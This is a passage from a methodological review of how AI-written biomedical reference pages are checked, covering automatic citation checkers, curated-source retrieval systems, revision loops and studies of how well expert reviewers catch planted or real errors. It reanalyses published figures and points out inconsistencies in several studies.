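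If the 100 cases are typical, around 860 of the 2,700 statements that Med-V1 flagged contradict their source, and the other two thirds are false alarms. Reading the flagged statements to find these errors is still much less work than reading all 57,000. Nobody checked the statements that Med-V1 passed, so the number of contradictions it missed is unknown.

### Adding outside knowledge

To catch claims that the evidence supports but that are false, some checkers consult a second source.

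**Knowledge graphs.** MedRAGChecker uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, such as one between aspirin and Reye's syndrome. Ji and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 split answers into claims and judge them, then trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to imitate it. The three models vote on each claim, and a model's vote counts for more on the types of verdict it is good at. Checking a claim this way costs about $0.0004, compared with $0.02 for GPT-4.1, so a page with 40 claims would cost less than two cents.

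The graph matters only when it strongly disagrees with the text. Let p be the estimated probability that the retrieved text supports the claim, and s the graph's score for how plausible the claim is. If p is above 0.7 and s is below 0.3, the program combines them into a new probability P:

logit(P) = β · logit(p) + (1 − β) · logit(s), where logit(x) = log[x / (1 − x)]

Otherwise P is simply p. The constant β sets how much weight the text gets.

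Ji and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved text doesn't mention Reye's syndrome, and the text check wrongly gives p = 0.93. The graph gives s = 0.05. In the published example, the combined score P is 0.18, and the program rejects the claim. But that result requires a β of about 0.26. The recommended β of 0.7 gives P = 0.72, and the dangerous claim passes. An optional step that rescales the graph's scores might change this, but a builder should test such cases before relying on the graph.

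The size of the graph also affects the results. DRKG, a graph built for finding new uses for old drugs, covered 63% of the pairs of terms in the claims, and BioPortal, a collection of medical vocabularies, covered 94%. The checker labelled 19.9% of claims as contradicted without a graph, 21.1% with DRKG and 15.0% with BioPortal, averaged over the three main models that wrote the answers. The answers were the same each time, so only the checker's verdicts changed. With BioPortal, the share of supported claims rose for all three models, which is hard to reconcile with the combining rule because that rule can only lower a claim's support score.

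Only human labels can show whether the new verdicts are better, and here the evidence is weak. The reported accuracy of 87.4% measures agreement with GPT-4.1, not with people. It also depends heavily on the easiest verdict, that the evidence does not address the claim. The F1 score was 95 out of 100 for that verdict, but 53 for supported claims and 41 for contradicted ones, so the checker often misses or misjudges contradictions. The checker also copies GPT-4.1's opinions, which GPT-4o shared on 96% of the claims from research questions but on only 32% of those from a Reddit medical forum.

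Ji and colleagues asked two annotators to judge 86 claims on which the verdicts with and without the graph differed. They report that the annotators agreed with the graph version 69.8% of the time and with the text-only version 63.4%. These figures cannot both be right. If one version accepts a claim and the other doesn't, an annotator can agree with only one of them, so the two percentages should add up to no more than 100. The annotators also had to judge from the retrieved passages alone, so the graph version got no credit for catching a false claim that the passages support.

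The results by subject are more plausible. The graph corrected about 70% of the changed verdicts on drug treatments and side effects but only 51% of those on genes and diseases, so it may be more useful for drug pages than for gene pages.

Ji and colleagues count only contradicted claims as hallucinations, while the Med-V1 study also counts claims that the source does not address. This difference can change which model appears to hallucinate less. On one set of research questions, GPT-4.1 judged that the evidence contradicted 3.3% of the claims by the model Meditron3 and 5.2% of those by another model, Med42. But 31% of Meditron3's claims lacked support, compared with 8% of Med42's.

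**Wikipedia as a second source.** In *FActBench*, Afzal, Vladika and Matthes (2025) compared two automatic checking methods with human scores. The first was an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, which reasoned about each claim before giving a verdict, and the second was a small model trained to check whether a text entails a claim. They also tried accepting a claim only if both methods accepted it. Each method first checked claims against the source document, if there was one, and then checked the rejected claims against Wikipedia. Annotators with a medical background gave 80 of the texts a score out of 100 for factual correctness.

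| Type of text | Annotators | LLM judge | Entailment model | Both must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of an article | 84.0 | 96.9 | 85.4 | 83.5 |
| Plain-language summary | 88.7 | 97.6 | 91.1 | 88.9 |
| Answer from supplied passages | 87.3 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Answer from memory | 62.7 | 88.2 | 31.6 | 31.3 |

The LLM judge accepted too many claims for every type of text, and it accepted every claim in the answers written from supplied passages. Accepting a claim only if both methods accepted it gave results close to the annotators' for the first three types of text, but rejected far too many claims in answers written from memory. The table compares averages, which can match even if a method accepts too many claims in some texts and too few in others.

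Letting the judge use Wikipedia also changes what the score measures. In the full benchmark, the judge accepted 25% of the claims in GPT-4o mini's answers when checking them against only the supplied passages, and 97% when it could also use Wikipedia. The second figure is weak evidence that the passages support the answers. A builder who wants to check whether a page's citations support its claims should leave Wikipedia out or report the two results separately.

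A simpler check is to look up names in an ontology (a standard catalogue of terms), such as the Cell Ontology. In *From Knowledge Generation to Knowledge Verification*, Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT produce thousands of pairs linking a disease to a drug, a gene or a symptom. They searched for every name and its synonyms in the relevant ontology, then counted a pair as verified if at least one PubMed abstract contained both names.

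| | Names found in the ontology | Pairs with a disease found in abstracts from 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 91% | 90% |
| Genes | 80% | 89% |
| Symptoms | 61% | 62% |

The low figures for symptoms are largely due to differences in wording. For example, ChatGPT wrote "seizures" where the ontology has "febrile convulsion". Hamed and colleagues call the missing terms unverified rather than wrong.

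The lookup is good at catching invented names and identifiers. ChatGPT often gave invalid identifiers even when the names were correct. In one sample, it gave hypertension the disease ontology number 9351 instead of 10763.

Neither test can establish that a drug treats a disease. The sample pairs include breast cancer with carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, and asthma with zidovudine, an HIV drug. All four names are real, so they would pass the ontology check, and each pair would pass the PubMed check if a single abstract mentioned both terms, even to report that the drug had no effect. A high verification rate therefore shows that ChatGPT uses real medical terms and tends to pair ones that researchers write about together. A page builder can use these lookups to catch misspelt genes and false identifiers, but still needs an entailment check to test whether the source supports the sentence's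 claim.

### When experts and a model score the same citations

The 2025 round of TREC BioGen allows a direct test of automatic checking, because experts and an LLM, Llama-3.3, judged the same citations. *BioACE* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) describes the automatic scoring system. The overview by Gupta and colleagues averages the expert and automatic scores over the same 30 questions, so the two kinds of score are comparable for the 17 fully judged entries.

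| Entry | Support rate: experts | Support rate: Llama-3.3 | Contradict rate: experts | Contradict rate: Llama-3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam, Llama 8B | 92% | 98% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| HLTCOE, GPT-5 | 70% | 94% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| HLTCOE, LG searcher | 64% | 94% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| GEHC | 52% | 94% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Uniud, Llama 8B, similarity search | 23% | 41% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 63% | 89% | 3.3% | 1.2% |

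Llama-3.3 gave every entry a higher support rate than the experts did, but it ranked the entries in roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Much of that agreement comes from identifying the weakest entries. It gave twelve of the 17 entries rates between 92% and 98%, while the experts' rates for the same twelve ranged from 52% to 92%. Among those twelve, the correlation was 0.74.

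A little algebra shows how a checker can rank systems usefully and still flatter them. Let s be the true support rate, taking the experts as correct. Let a be the share of supporting citations that the checker accepts, and b the share of other citations that it wrongly accepts. The measured rate m is then:

m = a·s + b·(1 − s)

An automatic checker ranks systems correctly if it accepts supported claims more often than unsupported ones, and if both acceptance rates are the same for every system. But if it accepts a large share of unsupported claims, even a poor system gets a high score. For example, suppose a checker accepts every supported claim and 80% of unsupported ones. Two systems with 40% and 70% of their claims supported would then score 88% and 94%.

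The BioGen figures imply that b was very large for some entries. For the LG searcher entry, even if Llama-3.3 accepted every citation that the experts accepted, it must also have accepted about 84% of those they rejected. For the Uniud entry, the same equation shows that b cannot have been more than about 53%. This difference probably arose because the two systems made different kinds of mistakes. Experts judged half of Uniud's cited articles irrelevant, and irrelevant articles are easy to reject. They judged 86% of the LG searcher's articles relevant, so many of its bad citations were on the right subject, and Llama-3.3 seems to have accepted them for that reason even though they didn't support the claim.

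A better search engine can therefore make an automatic score less trustworthy, because its mistakes are harder to spot. This also explains how automatic scores can rank entries incorrectly. Llama-3.3 gave the GEHC and GPT-5 entries almost identical support rates, but the experts scored them 18 points apart.

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that automatic scores are less reliable when the same model writes and judges the text. Several BioGen entries used Llama models, but Llama-3.3 also gave generous scores to the GPT-5 entry, so a preference for its own model family cannot fully explain its scoring.

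Llama-3.3 was least reliable at detecting contradictions. Experts found nearly three times as many as it did on average, and about 13 times as many in the LG searcher entry. This lenient judge gave Sahoo and colleagues a perfect score for contradictions and the 98.8% citation coverage that they present as direct validation of their design. Llama-3.3 also found no contradictions in the GEHC entry in the table, but experts found some and rejected nearly half its citations.

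SourceCheckup's automatic judge agreed with doctors far better than this, so a lenient checker isn't inevitable. But a builder can't tell how lenient a checker is without having experts label a sample of citations from the builder's own pages. The sample gives estimates of a and b, and rearranging the equation gives the corrected rate:

s = (m − b) / (a − b)

Suppose the checker accepts 94% of citations, and we estimate from the sample that it accepts 98% of supported citations (a = 0.98) and 80% of unsupported ones (b = 0.80). The corrected support rate is then 78%, but if b is really 0.85, it is 69%. Because a small error in b changes the result this much, the sample needs many citations that experts reject, especially citations of papers on the right subject.

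## Reducing errors: curated sources and revision of the draft

Builders can reduce the number of unsupported claims on a page before a person reads it. They can limit the model to curated sources, which are reference works and databases whose entries experts select and maintain, or have a program delete or rewrite claims that fail an automatic check. Both methods help somewhat but tend to make pages less complete.

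### A system limited to LiverTox

LiverTox is a reference work from the US National Institutes of Health on how drugs can injure the liver. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system that retrieves only from LiverTox. They split 1,343 drug entries into 8,759 segments of about 1,500 characters, each labelled with its drug and section. When a question names a drug, the system searches only that drug's entry, which should prevent mix-ups between related drugs, like the one between weekly and daily diabetes injections. It ranks the segments by similarity to the question, gives extra weight to the clinically important sections, and passes the top five to the model.

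Three liver specialists wrote 25 questions and scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them. Four models answered using segments of LiverTox. GPT-4o also answered from memory, once without restrictions and once when told to refer only to LiverTox, which it could not look up.

| System | Accuracy | Completeness | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with LiverTox segments | 4.58 | 4.26 | None |
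| Claude 3 Opus with LiverTox segments | 4.40 | 4.10 | None |
| Claude 3 Haiku with LiverTox segments | 4.30 | 3.98 | None |
| Mistral 7B with LiverTox segments | 3.78 | 3.56 | None |
| GPT-4o from memory | 3.64 | 3.50 | Several |
| GPT-4o from memory, told to use only LiverTox | 3.24 | 3.36 | Several |

The instruction had no measurable benefit, and it made the errors more convincing. LiverTox gives the antidepressant duloxetine a rating of B, meaning a likely cause of liver injury, and lists onset as usually within one to six months. GPT-4o gave a rating of C and an onset of one to eight weeks, "according to the LiverTox database".

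The other four systems had no hallucinations, which is encouraging, but they were tested on only 25 questions. A system that hallucinated in one answer out of nine would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 25 answers. Rao and colleagues also counted any statement missing from LiverTox as a hallucination, even if it was a correct fact from a newer paper. Mistral 7B had no hallucinations by this measure, yet its accuracy score was barely above that of GPT-4o answering from memory.

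All the questions used the generic names of well-documented drugs. Brand names and drugs with sparse entries would be a harder test, and a collection of drug pages includes many of both.

### DrugGPT and BioThings Explorer

*A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes DrugGPT, a system of three models. The first identifies the drugs, symptoms and diseases in a question and decides what knowledge the answer needs. The second extracts that knowledge from a graph linking diseases, symptoms and drugs, built from the reference site Drugs.com, the UK National Health Service website and PubMed. The third writes the answer, with instructions to use only the extracted knowledge and show where it came from. Because PubMed indexes research of varying quality, DrugGPT is only partly limited to curated sources.

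| Test | GPT-4 | DrugGPT |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam questions | 83.5% | 88.2% |
| Side effects in published case reports | 60.2% | 83.7% |
| Effects with alcohol and in pregnancy | 46.5% | 91.8% |
| Whether two drugs interact | 62.8% | 97.1% |
| Whether a drug interacts with Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | 56.5% | 93.5% |

Of DrugGPT's three models, the one that retrieves knowledge made the most difference, but removing any of them made DrugGPT perform worse than GPT-4. The biggest gains were on lookup questions, and the answer key for the vaccine test came from Drugs.com, which DrugGPT had access to. Half of the answers in the other interaction test also came from the Drugs.com interaction checker. These results show that DrugGPT can find the right entry, which is useful, but they don't test whether the entry is accurate.

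DrugGPT had a smaller advantage in the comparison closest to page writing. Two medical experts compared 100 sets of hospital discharge instructions without knowing which system had written them. They judged DrugGPT's version more factual in 47% of cases and GPT-4's in 33%, with the rest tied.

Joy and Su (2025) ran the most relevant test for gene pages in *Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks*. They used BioThings Explorer, a service that queries 61 biomedical data sources at once. A program turned the results into short statements, such as that a drug inhibits a gene, and added them to the prompt. The questions came from DrugMechDB, a curated database of how drugs work.

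On 798 questions about which gene matters most to a drug's effect, GPT-4o mini got 51% right without the added facts and 75.8% with them. The larger GPT-4o improved less, from 69.8% to 78.6%. On 201 questions about which biochemical a drug affects, the added facts raised the number of GPT-4o's answers that nearly matched the key from 30 to 53. They helped little on 842 questions that gave a disease and a biological process and asked for a drug, where GPT-4o's near matches rose only from 129 to 144.

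Curated facts can also introduce errors. They turned 119 of GPT-4o's wrong gene answers into right ones, but its total of right answers rose by only about 70, so roughly 50 right answers must have become wrong. Filtering the facts by relevance does not work equally well for all questions. Joy and Su found that the gain on biochemical questions remained after they removed 90% of the statements, but the gain on questions about biological processes disappeared when they removed more than 40%. A page with several sections may therefore need a different cut-off for each.

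### Gaps, delays and errors in the reference work

A curated source keeps out most retracted papers and weak studies, but a page based on it will also lack whatever the curators have missed. Joy and Su note that BioThings Explorer has little on single-cell data, the microbiome, or the chemical marks that switch genes on and off. A cell type page that relied on it would have little information in the area where researchers most need help.

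An outdated entry in a curated source is harder to notice than a missing one because it still looks complete, as the US metformin label did before 2016. Developers could add a literature search for anything newer than the curated entry. That search would bring back the weak studies that the restriction to curated sources was meant to exclude, so developers should at least label the statements that come from it.

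Curated sources contain plain mistakes too. The models in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* found a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline document, as well as mathematically invalid scoring formulas and wrong definitions of tumour stage that human reviewers had overlooked. They found these only when they were prompted to do an audit. When prompted to write an update, they tended to copy existing errors, including an invalid trial number from a published paper.

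The strictest way to rely on curated sources is to leave out the language model. According to *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (2026), WormBase, a database on nematode worms, pioneered gene summaries that a program assembles from curated entries by fixed rules. Such a program cannot add facts from memory, as a language model can, but it also cannot use anything that curators have not yet entered, which is nearly everything for most genes and RNAs.

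### LitSumm, from sentences to a published page

RNAcentral is a public database of non-coding RNAs, molecules that a cell copies from its DNA but doesn't translate into protein. It had no summaries of its own and too few curators to write them. *LitSumm* (Green, Ribas and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to produce more than 4,600 summaries.

1. **Collecting sentences.** A program searches open-access articles for the RNA's names and extracts every sentence that mentions it. If it finds fewer than five, it writes nothing.
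2. **Selecting.** The prompt has room for about 1,900 words. For most RNAs everything fits. For well-studied ones, the program groups similar sentences and takes some from each group, to cover as many topics as possible.
3. **Drafting.** The model writes a summary from the sentences, under instructions to cite them and to use no outside sources.
4. **Checking references.** A program tests whether there is at least one reference for every two sentences, whether each has the right format and appears in the input, and whether the references are spread through the text instead of bunched together. A failure triggers a prompt written for that fault, up to a limit of four attempts.
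5. **Checking consistency.** The model breaks the summary into points, judges each true or false against the input sentences, and explains why.
6. **Revising.** The model rewrites the summary using those explanations, and the program checks the references again.

The process took 29 seconds and cost five cents per summary, or about $230 in all. At first, 2.1% of drafts failed the reference check, and 0.5% still failed after retries. The consistency check flagged 17.3% of summaries, and 8.5% still failed after revision. The same model wrote, judged and revised the text, so these figures don't measure the actual error rate.

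The preprint version, *LitSumm* (Green, Ribas and colleagues, 2023), includes a worked example on the RNA CTBP1-DT. The draft linked the effect of the protein ETV5 on this RNA to DNA damage. The checker rightly rejected the link because the source sentences did not mention DNA damage in connection with ETV5, and the revision removed it. The checker also rejected a statement that DNA damage increases the translation of CTBP1-DT, because the source had "DDUP translation" instead. If DDUP is the product of the same gene, as the context suggests, the revision deleted a correct statement because the source used a different name.

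Four of the study's authors rated a sample of 50 summaries against the input sentences, though one rated only the 21 in their specialty. They report that 94% were good or excellent, but the three who rated all 50 judged five, seven and nine of them inadequate. The strictest, a professional curator, found false information in all nine.

Most of the inadequate summaries combined facts from different papers badly or attached a reference to the wrong sentence. The consistency check tends to miss bad combinations because each fact does appear in the input. Working from isolated sentences also caused problems, as when the model expanded "DFU" to "diabetic foot ulcer" although its input mentioned neither diabetes nor feet. Green and colleagues now advise against relying on grouped sentences alone and suggest running a separate search for each section of a summary.

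It isn't clear how well the last safeguard worked. The database is supposed to hide summaries that fail a check. Only 4,226 summaries passed the final consistency check, but the database displays summaries for 4,602 RNA sequences. The few RNAs that share a sequence cannot explain a gap of nearly 400. Either the figures leave out a step or the database displays some summaries that failed.

*RNAcentral in 2026* (Green, Ribas and colleagues, 2025) reports that each summary carries a feedback link and a warning about AI-generated content. It also identifies another weakness, that a paper mentioning an RNA in passing can influence the summary as much as one devoted to it. The team planned a second version for mid-2026 that would filter out such papers before drafting.

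### Measuring a draft before and after revision

LitSumm's figures don't show whether revised summaries were better than the drafts. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) had medically trained raters compare draft and revised answers to medical questions. GPT-4o wrote the drafts from retrieved guideline passages. A program then split each answer into claims, ran a new search for each claim, and asked the model whether the passages supported it. The model rewrote the claims it judged unsupported, for up to three rounds, and then rewrote the whole answer.

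| Questions | Answers improved | Answers made worse | Share of false claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 20% | 8% | 78% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| 40 real cases from a hospital tumour board | 50% | 7.5% | 46% |
| 65 on neurology | 7.7% | 3% | 52% |

Revision helped more often than it hurt on every set, but outside the set used for tuning it still missed about half of the false claims. Results for a reference page will probably be nearer to the second and fourth rows than to the third, because a reference page mostly restates its sources, while the tumour board cases required judgement about individual patients. The 50% figure is also less secure because only one person rated those answers, whereas four physicians rated the answers to the 60 cancer questions without seeing each other's ratings.

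Running a new search for each claim worked better than reusing the passages behind the original answer, perhaps because those passages may have caused the model's errors. The process used about ten times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) as writing the answer. A much simpler method, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, did better with GPT-4o on an automatically scored test of guideline knowledge but worse with two small open models. Vladika and colleagues point out that claim-by-claim checking also gives readers a source for every statement, which self-criticism does not.

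*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, November 2026) examined mistakes made during correction. GPT-5.4 answered 160 heart disease questions from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the claims against four European guidelines. The researchers repeated this with different search settings, for 1,920 runs in total, and audited all 606 claims that the checker rejected on its first pass.

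| What the audit found | Rejected claims |
|---|---|
| A real hallucination | 284 |
| A mistake by the checker | 235 |
| A difference between the guideline and another source | 50 |
| A difference between versions of a guideline | 37 |

Fewer than half of the rejections were justified. The 87 claims in the last two rows were rejected because one edition of one reference work was treated as the truth. In 85% to 95% of cases, the program kept rewriting until the checker rejected nothing more, but this did not make the answers correct. Correction had introduced 35% of the real errors that the audit found in the final answers.

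Masimov and colleagues report that the procedure reduced genuine errors in the final answers to 1.7%. That figure probably leaves out errors the checker missed. Based on a doctor's review of 100 accepted claims, an estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). If errors are independent, an answer with seven accepted claims has about a 20% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.968^7), or about 5% at the lower end of the interval.

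A single run of the check caught only 36% to 41% of the known hallucinations, while three runs pooled together caught 71% to 80%. Repeating the check is affordable, since the whole project cost $52, but each extra run can add false alarms.

Replacing a bad citation is harder than spotting one. *AtomCite* (2026) tested a program that checks page references in long, non-medical documents and can keep, change or remove them. The program changed or removed at least 97% of 1,909 confirmed errors and kept 88% to 95% of 450 good references, depending on the model. It chose the wrong replacement page more often when it searched further from the cited page.

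With those rates, the program is more useful for a document with many bad references than for a page whose references are mostly good. On a page with 90 good citations and ten bad ones, at the better of the two retention rates, it would fix or remove nearly all the bad ones but also wrongly change about five good ones.

### Deleting claims and leaving sections blank

A program can delete a claim that it cannot repair. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared deletion with gentler repairs and found that the gentler repairs kept more of the text but removed fewer of the hallucinations that an LLM judge identified. The program also edited 83.5% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean. LLM judges considered most of these answers faulty before the edits, so it isn't clear whether the edits removed errors that the annotators had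 missed or damaged sound text.

Whether deletion is worthwhile depends on how good the draft already is. Let u be the share of claims that are unsupported, r the share of those that the checker flags, and f the share of sound claims that it flags by mistake. Deleting everything flagged removes more bad claims than good ones only if:

r · u > f · (1 − u)

On their tuning set, Vladika and colleagues found that the checker flagged 78% of unsupported claims (r = 0.78) and 4% of supported ones (f = 0.04). At these rates, deleting flagged claims removes more unsupported claims than supported ones only when more than about 5% of claims are unsupported. On a page with 40 claims, 10 of them unsupported, the program would delete about eight unsupported claims and one supported claim. If only one claim were unsupported, it would delete on average 0.8 unsupported claims and 1.6 supported ones. An editor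 might still accept this, since a false sentence usually does more harm than a missing one. Warnings are an exception. If the checker flags the sentence on lactic acidosis because the cited abstract doesn't mention it, the citation is poor, but deleting the sentence would be a harmful omission. Flagged warnings should go to a person or trigger a new search.

The same trade-off applies to whole sections and pages. LitSumm requires at least five source sentences for a summary, which prevents the model from padding when it has almost nothing to work from. All five can come from one paper, however, so the rule doesn't ensure agreement between studies. Green and colleagues report that of RNAcentral's 45 million sequences, 1.5 million are linked to at least one paper, and most of those to very few. A system that writes summaries only when it has enough source text must therefore leave nearly all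 entries without one.

Some sections will be left blank even though published evidence exists. PaperQA2 declined to answer about a fifth of the LitQA2 questions, although every one of them had an answer in a published paper. If a page builder declined at the same rate, about one section in five would be empty because the search or the model had fallen short. Readers can't distinguish these gaps from a real lack of evidence, and if a drug page has no section on pregnancy, they may assume there is no known risk. A fixed list of headings helps because the page can state under each empty heading which sources the program searched, on what date, and that it did not find enough to write the section.

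## What expert reviewers catch and miss

After the automatic checks, a person usually reads the page before it goes online. Tan and colleagues explain that editors of the Cell Ontology, a catalogue of cell types, give everything a model writes the same expert review as text written by hand.

### The Cell Ontology's procedure

A request for a new cell type starts as a ticket. An editor decides whether the request makes sense and whether the definition needs a literature search. If a search is needed, the editor enters a standard prompt into Perplexity Pro, a commercial service that searches the web and writes answers with references.

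The prompt requires one paragraph of 80 to 120 words that starts with the general class of the cell and then gives the features that set it apart. The paragraph should include marker genes only if they are crucial, and it must name the species in which researchers found them. The prompt's sample shows why the species matters, since tuft cells occur in the pancreatic duct of humans and rats but not of healthy mice. References go next to the statements they support, so the editor can tell which paper supports which claim.

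Editors sometimes run the prompt several times to get a better draft. They then check the claims against the references, delete any that aren't supported, and cut general information that adds nothing to the definition. An AI agent adds the finished text to the catalogue's files. Automatic tests check for logical conflicts, such as placing a cell type in an animal that doesn't have it, and a human curator reads the proposed change before it goes into the catalogue.

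A definition this short may contain only six or eight claims, so an editor can realistically check them all. A drug page with 40 claims takes far longer to check.

Tan and colleagues also want a program to check each edit before the editor does. Their checker, CLARA, uses PaperQA2 to check whether each assertion's references support it. In a pilot with 689 assertions, CLARA's precision and recall were both above 0.9. They don't state whether recall means the share of supported assertions it found or the share of unsupported ones. If it means the unsupported ones, CLARA could still miss almost one in ten of them.

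### What the 71% for CellGuide means

The editors also review CellGuide's longer LLM-written descriptions for the catalogue. They reject a description only if it contains clear errors or if, for a very general cell type, it merely lists the subtypes. So far they have accepted 434 of 607, or 71%.

Tan and colleagues report that 183 remain, but 607 minus 434 is 173. The total of 607 is probably correct, because 434 is 71% of 607 but 70% of 617. They also say that all 607 were reviewed and that the remainder await review, which can't both be true.

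The 71% is therefore not an accuracy rate. The editors may not have reviewed some or all of the other 29% yet, so those descriptions can't be counted as failures. A description with a weak citation or a slight overstatement could also pass, because the rule excludes only clear errors. Tan and colleagues don't report how many errors the editors found.

### Blind ratings and the confidence of the rater

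Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2024) measured quality in *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)*. DRAGON-AI retrieves similar entries from a catalogue and has a model write a definition in the same style. It doesn't search the literature, so the study tests whether experts notice faults in fluent text when they have no citations to help or mislead them.

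The study covered 40 to 50 terms from each of nine catalogues, including those for cell types and diseases. Most of the terms were newer than the models' training data. Ontology editors and curators scored the definitions from 1 to 5, where 3 was acceptable, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

| Who wrote the definition | Accuracy | Consistency with the catalogue | Overall usefulness |
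|---|---|---|---|
| Human curators | 4.33 | 4.13 | 4.07 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.06 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| GPT-4 | 3.97 | 3.69 | 3.57 |
| Nous-Hermes 13B | 3.78 | 3.57 | 3.39 |

The curators' lead over the models is statistically significant, but the difference between the two GPT models isn't. The models came closer to the curators on accuracy than on overall usefulness. All three models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

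The finding about the raters will probably hold for longer. Raters could also state their confidence in each score, from 1 to 5. When they were least confident, they scored the best model's definitions about as highly as the human ones. The gap widened as their confidence rose, with a correlation of 0.973. Several raters said they felt the AI was "gaslighting" them.

That correlation looks stronger than it is, because it relates averages at a handful of confidence levels, which hide the variation between individual ratings. Familiarity could also explain it, since the raters were ontology editors and curators, and some may have recognised human definitions that they or their colleagues had written. That would make them both more confident and more generous to the human text, even if they were no better at spotting errors.

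Toro and colleagues report good agreement between raters, but the formula they describe groups the scores by rater instead of by definition. A high value from that formula would mean that some raters were consistently stricter than others. Raters also differed on the LitSumm summaries and on hallucinations in the HemOnc.org synopses.

Medical imaging provides better evidence that expertise helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these results for the share of mammograms that they rated correctly:

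| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers performed almost equally when the suggestions were correct, so a test with only correct suggestions would not have shown which readers to trust. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

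A builder should match reviewers to topics rather than rely on general seniority, because a specialist in immune cells may be a novice on retinal neurons. Asking reviewers to rate their confidence on each page takes little effort, and pages with low ratings can go to someone else. Averaging a confident reviewer's low score with an unsure reviewer's high one would hide the confident reviewer's warning. Confidence is only a rough guide, though, because some people are confidently wrong. Including a few pages with known errors would show which reviewers find them.

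### Planted errors

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors in the text under review. Biro and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2025. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors each saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted answers, which they could edit before sending. Four of the answers contained errors. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors did not deal adequately with the errors. At that rate, a single reviewer would fix an error roughly 30% of the time.

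Training in the use of AI doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions.

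The doctors with flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

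Errors also get through in ordinary practice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya and found actively harmful recommendations from the model in 115 of them. Of those recommendations, 67 (58%) ended up in the final notes. The clinicians were treating patients at the time, so someone whose only task is to review a page should catch more of these errors.

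Some results are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists who supervised a model identified most of its hallucinations. They reported clinically significant ones in 6.5% of its responses, though this excludes any they missed. *For the record* cites a study in which human review of notes made by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A wrong word in a transcript often makes the sentence odd, so it is probably easier to spot than a false claim in fluent prose.

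In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, pharmacists caught 55% of prescription errors on their own and 98% with help from a model that pointed to possible problems. The average time per prescription fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes, with almost no change in false alarms. These were errors in prescriptions, not in a model's own writing, but the result suggests that a list of suspect claims would help a page reviewer more than an instruction to read carefully.

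### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

None of those experiments on AI advice tested the effect of citations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined how doctors use them. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering a question alone, they saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval system, with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

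CORA raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the cases in which following or resisting CORA determined whether the final answer was right.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician had been wrong: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
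| CORA was wrong and the physician had been right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians' judgement of the citations was generally useful. When most of the physicians rating a question thought a citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when most thought none did. But when CORA's answer was wrong and a citation seemed to support it, most physicians gave up a correct answer of their own.

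These physicians had to rate every passage, with the sentences on the topic highlighted, but they still mistook passages about the right disease or drug for proof of the specific answer. Automatic judges have the same weakness, as described in earlier sections, so a human reviewer may well accept the same bad citations that the program has already accepted.

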